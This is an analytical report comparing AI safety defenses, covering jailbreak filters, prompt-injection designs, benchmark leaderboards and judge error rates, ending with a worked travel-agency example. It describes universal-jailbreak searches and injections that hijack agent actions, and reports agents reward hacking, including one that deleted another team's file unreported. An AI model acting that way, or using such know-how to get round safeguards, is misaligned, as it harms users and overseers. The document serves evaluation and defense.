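Cunningham and colleagues' final system had a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% for their own version of the previous generation. They contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a sevenfold improvement, but that comparison is less close because the 0.38% came from a different system, a different list of topics and a small sample of conversations. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one.

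The reduction in computing also depends on the baseline. The advertised 40-fold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four. The reduction from the previous generation is about 29-fold, which is still large enough to matter.

The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks from the rates. If the previous generation and the final system were equally easy to break, chance would produce a gap at least this favorable to the final system about 15% of the time. The red-teaming rounds also differed in their rewards, some of their questions, and the model behind the filters. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, no participant found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Participants in the two-stage filter's bounty program didn't find one either, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for that filter,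 using automated tools and considerable effort.

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the previous-generation system and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the previous generation refused almost twice as much as the exchange classifier. Matching refusal rates on a public dataset is much better than using default thresholds, but it doesn't guarantee that the rates will match on a company's own traffic.

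These overall rates also don't show that false alarms are more common on some topics. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in refusals on harmless chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other filters did. A refusal rate that is 0.05% across all users could be much higher for chemists.

### Security, efficiency and utility in one test

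Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail configurations for security, efficiency and utility. They measured security by the attack success rate (ASR) and the pass rate, averaged over the nine attacks on Llama 3 8B described earlier. They measured efficiency by the response time and graphics memory each guardrail added. They measured utility by the false positive rate on two sets of harmless prompts: 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench that only look harmful.

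No guardrail was best on every measure. GuardReasoner, a language model that reasons step by step before giving a verdict, had the lowest ASR when it checked inputs (13.5%, compared with 23.7% for the unguarded model), but it used the most memory and was among the slowest. GradientCuff used almost no extra memory and had an ASR of 14.8%, but it was slow and flagged 8.3% of the ordinary instructions, more than any other guardrail. A version of SelfDefend added almost no delay but had the highest false positive rate on OR-Bench, 22.1%.

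An output filter added more delay than an input filter built on the same model, because an output filter has to wait for the defended model's reply. An input filter can save time on attacks, because the defended model never writes a reply to a blocked prompt. Measuring delay on attacks can therefore make a filter look faster than it is for ordinary users.

Wang and colleagues also combine five measures into one score by rescaling each from 0 (the worst guardrail) to 1 (the best) and taking the unweighted average. Prompt Guard comes first, with about 0.83, although it let through 60% of the attacks. GuardReasoner's input version comes last, with about 0.51, despite having the lowest ASR. SmoothLLM ranks above it, even though attacks succeeded more often with SmoothLLM (30.3% ASR) than with no guardrail.

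Having no guardrail would score about 0.68 by the same formula and beat 7 of the 13 configurations, because it would get nearly full marks for delay, memory and false positives, which make up three fifths of the score. The separate measurements are far more useful than the average, but they compare only particular configurations, since the guardrails didn't run at matched false positive rates.

### Unfinished tasks and human review

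A defense can have a false positive rate of zero and still make an agent less useful. CaMeL, which makes an agent set its plan in advance, has no classifier to raise false alarms, but the agent can no longer do some tasks.

CaMeL also takes work to set up. The planning model writes the code that processes each tool's output before it receives any output, so someone has to specify the format in advance. An ordinary agent can work out the format from the output itself. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that agents using CaMeL were reasonably useful only after the researchers added the output formats to the tool descriptions. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job. That seems reasonable for a fixed set of tools, but less so for a company that adds new ones every week. A fair test would give the undefended agent the same descriptions, in case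 they help it as well.

The share of tasks completed is the natural way to compare such designs with filters. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured it for GPT-4o on AgentDojo while the agent was under attack:

| Defense | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Prompt injection detector | 32% |
| Spotlighting | 66% |
| Repeating the user's request | 70% |

The detector cut the number of completed tasks almost in half, while the two prompting methods increased it, probably by keeping the agent on its task. These figures don't measure security, and adaptive attacks defeat both prompting methods. Some of the unfinished tasks were impossible because the planted instruction had replaced information the agent needed, so testers should also report completion without attacks.

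The AgentDojo benchmark may understate how much designs like CaMeL reduce an agent's usefulness. *AgentDojo* (2024) suggests adding harder tasks to the existing 97, including ones that agents couldn't solve if they had to choose their tools in advance. An office with many such tasks would lose more usefulness than the benchmark shows.

Monitors create a different hidden burden, the time people spend reading alerts. At five minutes per alert, the strict filter from the million-message example would need about 210 full-time reviewers, and the lenient one would need 11. If the company could review only 200 alerts a day, picked at random, reviewers would find fewer than one attack a day with the strict filter and nearly eight with the lenient one, even though the strict filter flags almost twice as many attacks. To compare monitors, a company with a fixed review staff should set each monitor's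 threshold to produce as many alerts as the staff can read, then count the attacks the staff find with each.

Abbasi and colleagues report alerts in a form that makes false alarms easy to count. Among 1,000 agent sessions with 20 hijacks, one of their detectors would send 203 sessions to an analyst and catch about 15 hijacks. Another would send 58 and catch about 14. The second finds nearly as many hijacks while giving the analyst less than a third as many sessions to read. Both detectors examine finished sessions, though, so they reveal damage only after it has happened.

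### Dominance and trade-offs

One defense dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure that matters and better on at least one. The buyer can then choose between them without deciding how to weigh the measures. In StepShield's results, a monitor called ConstraintGuard is worse than its best rival on detection, false alarms and timing, so none of those measures is a reason to prefer it.

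*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) has examples of both dominance and a trade-off, from easy AgentDojo tasks under attack.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | User's tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 4.2% |
| First retrained version | 32% | 0.9% |
| Second retrained version | 28% | 0% |

Both retrained versions dominate the original. Per 1,000 cases, the second version completes about 36 fewer tasks than the first but prevents about 9 more attacks, or about four unfinished tasks for each additional attack prevented. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so a buyer should ask for a larger test before deciding how much they matter.

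Whether one defense dominates another depends on which measures are counted. Anthropic's final system dominates its previous generation on computing, vulnerabilities found and overall refusals, but a university chemistry department would also want to know how often it refuses chemistry questions. Compared with the two-stage filter, the final system refuses about 14 more queries per 100,000 but uses an eighth of the computing, so there is a trade-off even on the published measures.

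A buyer can compare the extra false alarms a filter raises with the extra attacks it catches. Each day, the strict filter raises about 19,000 more false alarms than the lenient one and catches 35 more attacks, or about 543 extra false alarms per additional catch. It is worth using if a missed attack costs more than 543 times as much as a false alarm. If each false alarm costs $2.50 in reviewer time, a missed attack would have to cost more than about $1,360. A stolen customer database probably costs that much, though a spam message doesn't.

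Some summary scores weigh missed attacks against false alarms without stating the weights. *RefusalBench* (2026), which compares 19 models on biology research prompts, argues that a refusal rate alone is inadequate and uses Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false positive rate. Here that is the refusal rate on dangerous prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. J is clearly better than a refusal rate alone for judging whether a model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, but it gives a percentage point of either rate equal weight. In the million-message example, one point of detection is 1 attack and one point of false positives is about 10,000 harmless messages, so choosing a filter by J would mean accepting up to 10,000 false alarms to stop one more attack.

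The weight given to a mistaken refusal should also depend on the subject. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging a request partly by how much the answer would help defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. A mistaken refusal does little harm if the user can rephrase a homework question, but much more if a security team is trying to stop an attack in progress. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) keeps restrictions on legitimate access separate from its measures of risk in biology, so readers can choose their own weights.

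## What shared benchmarks and leaderboards can settle

Few buyers can match attacks, judges, attacker effort and false positive rates across every product they consider. A shared benchmark does part of this for them, because one organization runs the same test on every system and publishes the results. The consortium MLCommons, the security company Gray Swan and FAR.AI all released such tests in the second half of 2026, but a top rank means something different in each.

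### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI compared the flagship models of four companies: Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built the attacks for *AI Security Leaderboard* from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. Some techniques carry the harmful request, and others add a persona, encode the text or send a scripted follow-up message. From more than 100 million valid combinations, the team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

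The 360 test requests cover five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 requests in each. Trying every combination on every request and model would have taken over two million attempts, so the team tested in stages. They first tried each combination on 8 requests in a domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and they tried the combinations that passed this second stage on all 72. A combination that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

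| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Spending per universal jailbreak found | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Estimated cost to a single attacker, outside biology | $102–$206 | $307–$581 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
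| The same in biology | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok in at least one domain, while none were universal against Claude or GPT in any domain. Chance can't explain differences this large. The expert mostly found more ways to exploit the same weaknesses, since the models and domains that were easiest to break were nearly the same for random and expert attacks.

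Grok and Gemini ran at their highest reasoning settings, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that did best, ran at a medium setting in the first stage. Timm and colleagues expect more reasoning to make a model harder to jailbreak. If they are right, the difference in settings put the top two models at a disadvantage, so it doesn't explain the ranking.

A newer version of a model wasn't always safer. Ten expert combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. FAR.AI plans to add models as companies release them. The July results predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Grok 4.7, so they are a poor guide to choosing among those models.

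### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 for Grok is what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 may be near copies of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which corrects for near copies and assumes an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first success. This attacker screens each combination on 8 requests and confirms promising ones on 103.

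The choice of estimate changes which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* names cyber as the cheapest domain in which to break Grok, at $24, but the single-attacker estimate for cyber is $206, the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The order of the models is the same under both estimates.

No combination worked against Claude or GPT, so Timm and colleagues can't divide by the number of successes. They use the rule of three instead. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share that would work is probably below 3 in 1,000. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 on average, and multiplying that by the cost of testing each one gives a lower bound on the average cost in dollars. A lucky attacker could pay much less. At a rate of 3 in 1,000, about a quarter of attackers would succeed within their first 100 combinations.

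The published bound of $14,200 also looks too high for an attacker who screens. Timm and colleagues give the same figure for an attacker who skips the screen and uses 103 requests on every combination. Under their formula, a combination that fails the screen takes only 8 requests. If $14,200 is right without screening, the bound with screening should be closer to $1,100. That is still roughly 2 to 11 times the estimates for the domains where Grok and Gemini broke, but not the "over a hundredfold" in FAR.AI's summary.

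The counts are firmer evidence than the dollar figures. If at most 3 in 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Claude and GPT, then universal jailbreaks were at least 21 times as common for Grok and at least 6 times as common for Gemini.

### Passing and failing the Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques reliably gets dangerous help from it. Failing the standard is strong evidence of a weakness, because rival companies' released products already stop the same attacks.

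Passing is much weaker evidence because the test leaves out every attack that learns from the target's replies, and these adaptive attacks were the most effective in Nasr and colleagues' study. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. Leaving out adaptive attacks can change the result. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6, but the UK AI Security Institute's experts did, with more access to the safeguards than a real attacker would have. Davies reported in 2025 that the institute had broken every system it had tested.

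The leaderboard also has no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would tie for first place. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's service blocked the 360 harmful requests, sent without any jailbreak, before the model began to answer. Claude Fable 5's service blocked all of them. That is the right result for these requests, but it doesn't show how many chemists and security engineers with harmless requests the same filters turn away.

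The blocking rates help explain the results in biology, the only domain where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. Every service blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests. Gemini's blocked 97% or more of them but under 3% of the plain requests in each of the other domains, and all of its universal jailbreaks were in those other domains. An early filter can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked only about 8% of the plain requests about explosives, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak there either.

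### A judge that misses a quarter of jailbreaks

To check its automated judge, FAR.AI's red team labeled 600 replies by hand. The judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks. With those error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the leaderboard's 75% threshold for "universal", so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

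In biology the judge missed a third of true jailbreaks. A jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67%, below the threshold, so the zeros in biology could partly come from the judge's errors. But the test found many universal jailbreaks for explosives, where the judge missed 27% and the same arithmetic would put them below the threshold too. The judge must therefore miss fewer of the replies that the strongest jailbreaks produce, perhaps because those replies are more complete. The zeros in biology are still evidence, though weaker than the zeros in cyber, where the judge missed 11%.

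Nobody knows the judge's miss rate for the two leading companies' models. The labeled sample included 100 replies each from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none was a true jailbreak, so the sample can't be used to measure how often the judge misses jailbreaks of these models. The rate could be different for them, but it would have to be extremely high to hide hundreds of universal jailbreaks.

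### The MLCommons benchmark and its Resilience Gap

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of harms and a different group of systems. It tests eight popular open models, whose weights anyone can download. Three are small enough to count as "accessible", and five are larger. The 264 starting prompts cover 11 hazards, from violent crime to defamation, with 24 prompts for each. Every system received each prompt as written and again inside jailbreaks. The benchmark has twelve attacks, but the results cover eleven because the judge couldn't handle one.

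Without an attack, 11.08% of replies were unsafe. With one, 18.65% were. MLCommons calls the difference the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = unsafe rate under attack − unsafe rate without an attack

The gap averages 7.57 percentage points overall, but it averages about 21 points for the accessible systems, which implies an average near zero for the larger ones. Maple and colleagues call this difference between the groups preliminary because there are so few systems. Their choice of attack settings may have widened it, because they kept the settings that worked best on three development models, two of which were small. One of those two, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, was also among the systems tested and had helped write the prompts for one attack. They noticed this after the test and disclosed it.

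The Resilience Gap measures how much worse a system gets under attack, not how safe it is. Suppose one system goes from 20% unsafe to 22%, and another goes from 1% to 8%. The first has a gap of 2 points and the second a gap of 7, but the first gives almost three times as many unsafe replies under attack. The same thing happens in the benchmark's results by hazard:

| Hazard | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Resilience Gap |
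|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

Violent crimes has the largest gap of all 11 hazards and sexual content the smallest, yet under attack the systems gave slightly fewer unsafe replies about violent crimes. A hazard that models almost always refuse has more room to get worse. (The 1.56% for violent crimes is 3 replies out of 192, so it is also a rough figure.)

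The gap is still useful to a developer. If the unsafe rate is high and the gap is small, the developer needs to improve ordinary refusals. A low rate with a large gap suggests a specific weakness against jailbreaks. A buyer should look first at the unsafe rate under attack. MLCommons bases each system's jailbreak grade on that rate, but for every grade except the highest, it divides the rate by a reference system's rate. A system is graded "Good" if its rate is between half and one and a half times the reference rate. If the reference system gave unsafe replies 20% of the time, a system at 28% would be "Good".

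The absolute rates are hard to trust. In a sample of 859 replies labeled by people, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any system's replies as unsafe. The benchmark's reported rates of 11.08% and 18.65% are far lower, so the sample's error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. Perhaps the sample had fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Nobody can therefore use the published error rates to correct the published results.

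Maple and colleagues argue that the judge is stable enough for grading systems relative to one another, because part of its error is common to all systems. They also acknowledge that the error may vary with the system and the attack, which can reverse a ranking.

### Systems that look safer under attack

Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative Resilience Gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to plain prompts. Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons. A system may fail to understand an encoded request and reply with something harmless, the judge may fail to understand an encoded answer, or the system may recognize the style of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains. They say the results don't show which of these happened.

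DeepSeek-V4-Pro is very unlikely to be generally robust. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past the model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests for the leaderboard.

The two tests covered different harms, but they probably differ more in how they count. MLCommons averages over eleven attacks of widely varying strength. Role-play and template attacks got unsafe replies 35.7% of the time and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format 32.8%, while most other categories were between 12% and 15%. If one attack always worked on a system and the other ten never did, the average would be about 9%, below the benchmark's overall unsafe rate without any attack. A system that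 anyone could break with a single known jailbreak would then have a negative gap. Publishing each system's result under its worst attack would expose this.

Testers could also put harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks to check whether a system is reacting to the jailbreak's style. A system that refuses those too has learned to recognize the style. This does little harm when the jailbreak encodes the request, since few honest users encode their questions, but it would do more harm with role-play, which novelists and game designers use every day.

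### What "safest" means in each test

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks. The one that drew the most news coverage measures a form of cheating called reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's checks without doing what the task was for. This test involves no attacker. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report.

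The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%. Because the score is an average, an agent with 4% could cheat occasionally in every scenario, or always in one and never in the others. The difference matters to a company whose work resembles that one scenario.

Cheating is also hard to judge. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both people and model judges can be unreliable at spotting it, and so plants loopholes whose use a program can detect. This gives a reliable count of cheating through the planted loopholes, but an agent may also find others.

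| Test | Systems | What counts as a failure | Outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Four closed flagship models, with the filters their companies run | A reusable jailbreak gets dangerous technical help on 75% of requests in a domain | Attacks that adapt, refusals of harmless requests |
| MLCommons | Eight open models | An unsafe reply to a jailbreak about any of 11 hazards | Closed models, conversations, agents |
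| Gray Swan's reward hacking test | 20 models working as agents | The agent cheats on an ordinary task | Users who want to cause harm |

One model can do well in one ranking and badly in another. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the security vendor F5 Labs, ranks Grok 4.7 at its "High" setting third among current models. Grok 4.7 came second to last in Gray Swan's cheating test, cheating in 50.9% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). These results are compatible because a model can resist hostile users and still take shortcuts when a well-meaning user gives it a job. Any claim that a model is the "safest" should therefore name the test. A company that wants an agent to manage its files should probably care more about the cheating result.

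The tracker also has jailbreak tests, which are closer to FAR.AI's. On requests about biological weapons, a single attempt succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. FAR.AI's count of zero universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gray Swan's 2.9% for a later OpenAI model don't show that OpenAI's safeguards got worse, because an attack that works on 3% of requests would raise Gray Swan's score but would never count as universal.

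Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions, where people can adapt to what the model does. In the November 2026 round, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models without knowing which model they faced. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the hardest model to break and 11.4% of the time against the easiest. Only about a quarter of the participants ever succeeded, so the rates depend heavily on who takes part. It is therefore reasonable to compare models within one round but risky to compare the same model's rate across rounds, because a more skilled crowd would make every model look worse.

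### GovAI's proposals for biological safeguards

Outside testers see only part of a company's defenses, so comparisons also depend on what companies report. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the research organization GovAI, makes seven recommendations for that reporting.

The first two are about comparing companies. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with the false positive rate on harmless prompts. They would also report in a standard way how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterward. FAR.AI's leaderboard covers how easily safeguards can be bypassed, but it gives one result for all of biology, and Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate.

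GovAI also wants results for each major deployment, because a company may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers. A figure for the public chatbot may not apply to a version with looser filters for approved laboratories. The three 2026 benchmarks report results by model, so a reader would learn little from them about that difference.

Two further recommendations are that developers state how safeguard requirements rise as a model becomes more helpful for biological misuse, and how they reassess safeguards after new findings. A 3% success rate for attackers is a bigger problem if the model can guide someone through a whole project than if it can only repeat a textbook. Comparing two models by jailbreak rate alone leaves out this difference in what they can do.

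The remaining recommendations are meant to protect legitimate research. Vetted scientists would get access with fewer restrictions, and developers would add other oversight to compensate. This could reduce false refusals for the people they affect most without weakening the filter for everyone else.

GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would combine test results with access controls and monitoring after release. These would be easier to use than a dozen separate figures, but without public rules for combining the parts, they could mislead in the same way as Wang and colleagues' combined score. Rating a deployment by its weakest essential part would be safer than averaging the parts.

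### Secret or public attacks?

All three testers keep their attacks at least partly secret, both because a published jailbreak helps criminals and because developers can fit a defense to a public test. The second reason matters for comparisons, since training on a test's prompts or tuning against its judge can raise the score without any gain against other attacks. Public prompts also end up in training data by accident, which may be part of the reason the guardrails in Young's study did worse on new prompts.

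When a test is secret, outsiders have to trust that the requests are valid and the judge is fair. Chouldechova and colleagues found the invalid requests in Chu's test only because they could read them. MLCommons withholds its attack prompts and the details of its judge. It also doesn't publish each system's results by hazard, because it can't yet give proper margins of error for them. That is responsible, but it means a company worried mainly about one hazard can't use the benchmark to choose a model. MLCommons does let authorized auditors and researchers see the full evidence, which solves part of the problem if the auditors are independent and can publish what they find.

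Attacks are harder to keep secret when testing closed models, because each one passes through the computers of the company that runs the model, and the company may be able to store it. MLCommons left out closed models partly for this reason, so its results don't cover the models that most businesses buy. FAR.AI accepted the exposure and also gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses. This was good for safety, but it meant those attacks were no longer a reliable test. If Grok's developer blocked all the combinations that worked in July, rerunning them would show a perfect score, whether or not the fix stopped anything else.

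FAR.AI could draw a new sample from its 100 million combinations, but these would still use the same 67 techniques. A defense built to recognize those techniques could do well on every sample and still be vulnerable to new ones. It would be better to add techniques that no developer has seen and report the results for old and new techniques separately. The results for old techniques show whether the defense stops known attacks, and a large difference between the two sets of results suggests that the developer has fitted the defense to the test.

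MLCommons could run a similar check with prompts it already has. Its general safety benchmark has a public practice set and a private official set, built to the same standard. Its jailbreak benchmark currently takes its starting prompts from the public set and will switch to the private one in a later release. Using both sets for at least one release, with the same attacks, would show how much of each system's score depends on prompts its developer could have seen.

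## A worked comparison of three defenses

Even a good shared benchmark leaves the buyer to decide how much each kind of attack matters. An invented travel agency illustrates how that decision can change the choice of defense. Its assistant chats with customers, reads suppliers' emails and web pages, and can send mail and issue refunds. The agency is considering three defenses:

- A is a jailbreak filter that checks customers' requests and the assistant's replies.
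- B is a detector that scans outside material for planted instructions.
- C is a design that limits what the assistant can do after it reads outside material.

The agency worries about three classes of attack. A customer may jailbreak the assistant to get forbidden text. A third party may plant an instruction that triggers an action, such as a refund to the wrong account. Planted text may also corrupt an answer without triggering an action, for example by making the assistant praise a bad hotel. One team spent the same amount of time designing attacks against each defense, then ran every attack against all three defenses. The table gives the invented attack success rates (ASRs) and costs.

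| Defense | Jailbreaks | Injections that trigger actions | Injections that corrupt an answer | Effect on harmless use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 50% | 80% of tasks completed |
| A | 20% | 48% | 48% | 0.5% of harmless requests refused |
| B | 58% | 25% | 30% | 2% of harmless requests refused |
| C | 60% | 1% | 50% | 73% of tasks completed |

No defense is best in every class. A does best against jailbreaks, B against corrupted answers and C against hijacked actions.

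C's results are uneven because of how such designs work. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that share a rule: once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger a harmful action. Some agents, such as CaMeL, fix their plan in advance. If a user asks such an agent to email today's schedule to the boss, an instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

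### Putting the costs in one unit

The costs of A and B are refused requests, while the cost of C is unfinished tasks. If the assistant would have completed 80% of the refused requests, A lowers task completion from 80% to 79.6% and B lowers it to 78.4%. C's 73% is therefore much the largest loss. (A and B don't run at matched false positive rates, so different thresholds could change both their costs and their ASRs.)

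C's seven-point loss is the same size as CaMeL's in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), where CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack and the undefended agent completed 84%. The loss can be far larger on tasks where the agent has to change its plan because of something it finds along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 such tasks. CaMeL completed none of them, while GPT-4o with no defense completed 53%. By the paper's count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need such replanning. If a fifth of the agency's tasks did and C failed them all, its task completion would fall from 73% to about 58%.

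B's false positive rate depends just as much on the choice of tasks. The material in AgentDyn includes legitimate instructions, such as a request to log in before paying. With the detector PIGuard, GPT-4o completed only 10% of the tasks even when there was no attack. Suppliers' emails also contain many legitimate requests, so the agency should measure B's false positives on its own mail before relying on the 2% figure.

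### Averaging over a mix of attacks

The simplest way to combine the three ASRs is to weight each one by how common that class of attack is. If 80% of attacks are jailbreaks and the other two classes are 10% each, A's average is 0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 48 + 0.1 × 48, or 25.6%.

| Jailbreaks / actions / answers | No defense | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 58.0% | 25.6% | 51.9% | 53.1% |
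| 10 / 70 / 20 | 51.0% | 45.2% | 29.3% | 16.7% |
| 10 / 20 / 70 | 51.0% | 45.2% | 31.8% | 41.2% |

Between the first mix and the second, the order of the defenses reverses completely, and the third mix puts B first.

These averages also give a stolen refund the same weight as a rude poem. Suppose the agency decides that a hijacked action does 10 times as much harm as a successful jailbreak, and a corrupted answer 3 times as much. Multiplying each class's share by its ASR and harm weight, then adding the results, gives the average harm per attack. With the 80/10/10 mix, that is 0.78 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.64 for C. A loses its large lead even though 80% of the attacks are still jailbreaks.

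The agency could try to base its mix on real attacks. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-facing servers, and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions. The largest group, 8,469, was meant to make a model produce garbage. Only 157 were meant to make it run a command, and 13 to extract secrets. Another 598 were traps that tell an AI agent to reveal itself, for instance by contacting an outside address. If these last three groups all count as attempts to trigger an action, such attempts make up about 5% of the total. If the agency used that share for its injections, B would have the lowest average ASR as long as jailbreaks made up less than about a third of all attacks.

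That would be a weak reason to buy B. The search looked for known phrases on public pages, so it would miss a carefully worded email to the agency. It also counted instructions on pages, not how often an assistant encounters them. Many of the instructions came from site owners who wanted to keep AI scrapers away. SecurityWeek reported that a similar scan by Google found pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to deter AI agents, along with some malicious attacks. Google notes that its source leaves out most social media.

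The agency's own incident log could also mislead it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give a hypothetical example in which attacks of type X succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type Y only 11%. Yet Y worked better than X for both elite attackers (91% compared with 50%) and ordinary attackers (10% compared with 5%). X looked more dangerous only because the elite attackers had mostly used it. If the most skilled people attacking the agency have so far preferred jailbreaks, its log could make injections look harder than they are.

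### Letting the attacker choose

Using the same mix for all three defenses assumes that attackers don't respond to what the agency installs. If the agency chose A because of the 80/10/10 mix and half of the jailbreakers switched to hijacking actions, the mix would become 40/50/10. A's average ASR would rise to 36.8%, while C's would have been 29.5%.

Brown and Cox show how a defender can go wrong by predicting a single attack. In their example, an attack has a 60% chance of success at one port and a 30% chance at another. A defender who expects the attacker to choose the first port puts all the defenses there, which saves 540,000 lives on average. But the attacker may find out beforehand whether the attack on the first port will work, and switch to the second port in the 40% of cases where it won't. Splitting the defenses between the ports then saves 576,000 lives. When the attacker's information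 is unknown, Brown and Cox recommend the option with the smallest maximum expected loss.

For the agency, that means calculating the harm from each class of attack and comparing the defenses on their worst class:

worst expected harm = the largest value of (harm weight × ASR) among the classes

| Defense | Jailbreaks (weight 1) | Actions (weight 10) | Answers (weight 3) | Worst expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
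| None | 0.60 | 5.00 | 1.50 | 5.0 |
| A | 0.20 | 4.80 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
| B | 0.58 | 2.50 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 1.5 |

Defense C ranks first because it nearly eliminates the most harmful of the three classes, even though it does nothing against the other two. Defense A is barely better than no defense.

*MultiRobustBench* (2023) rated 16 defenses for image classifiers by both their average and their worst case over several types of attack. *Position* (2024) suggests that the worst case may be more realistic where security is critical. Its definition of the worst case is stricter than the one in the table, because the attacker picks the most damaging attack separately for each input. An attacker who could test all three classes on the agency's assistant and then use the most harmful one that worked would do more damage than the table suggests. If success in one class were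 independent of success in the others, the expected harm would be 5.6 for A, 3.5 for B and 1.9 for C, which leaves their order unchanged.

The worst case can be too pessimistic, since not every attacker can or wants to switch attacks. A customer who wants forbidden text gains nothing from a misdirected refund. Even when it uses the worst case, the agency needs at least a rough estimate of how often it will be attacked. Ezell, in *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, defends assigning probabilities to terrorist attacks while acknowledging the limits of doing so. With 10 attacks per 10,000 tasks, all in the worst class, C would prevent 10 more units of harm than B, where one unit is the harm from one successful jailbreak, and would leave about 540 more tasks unfinished. C is then the better choice only if one successful jailbreak is worse than 54 unfinished tasks. With one attack per 10,000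 tasks, a successful jailbreak would have to be worse than 540 unfinished tasks.

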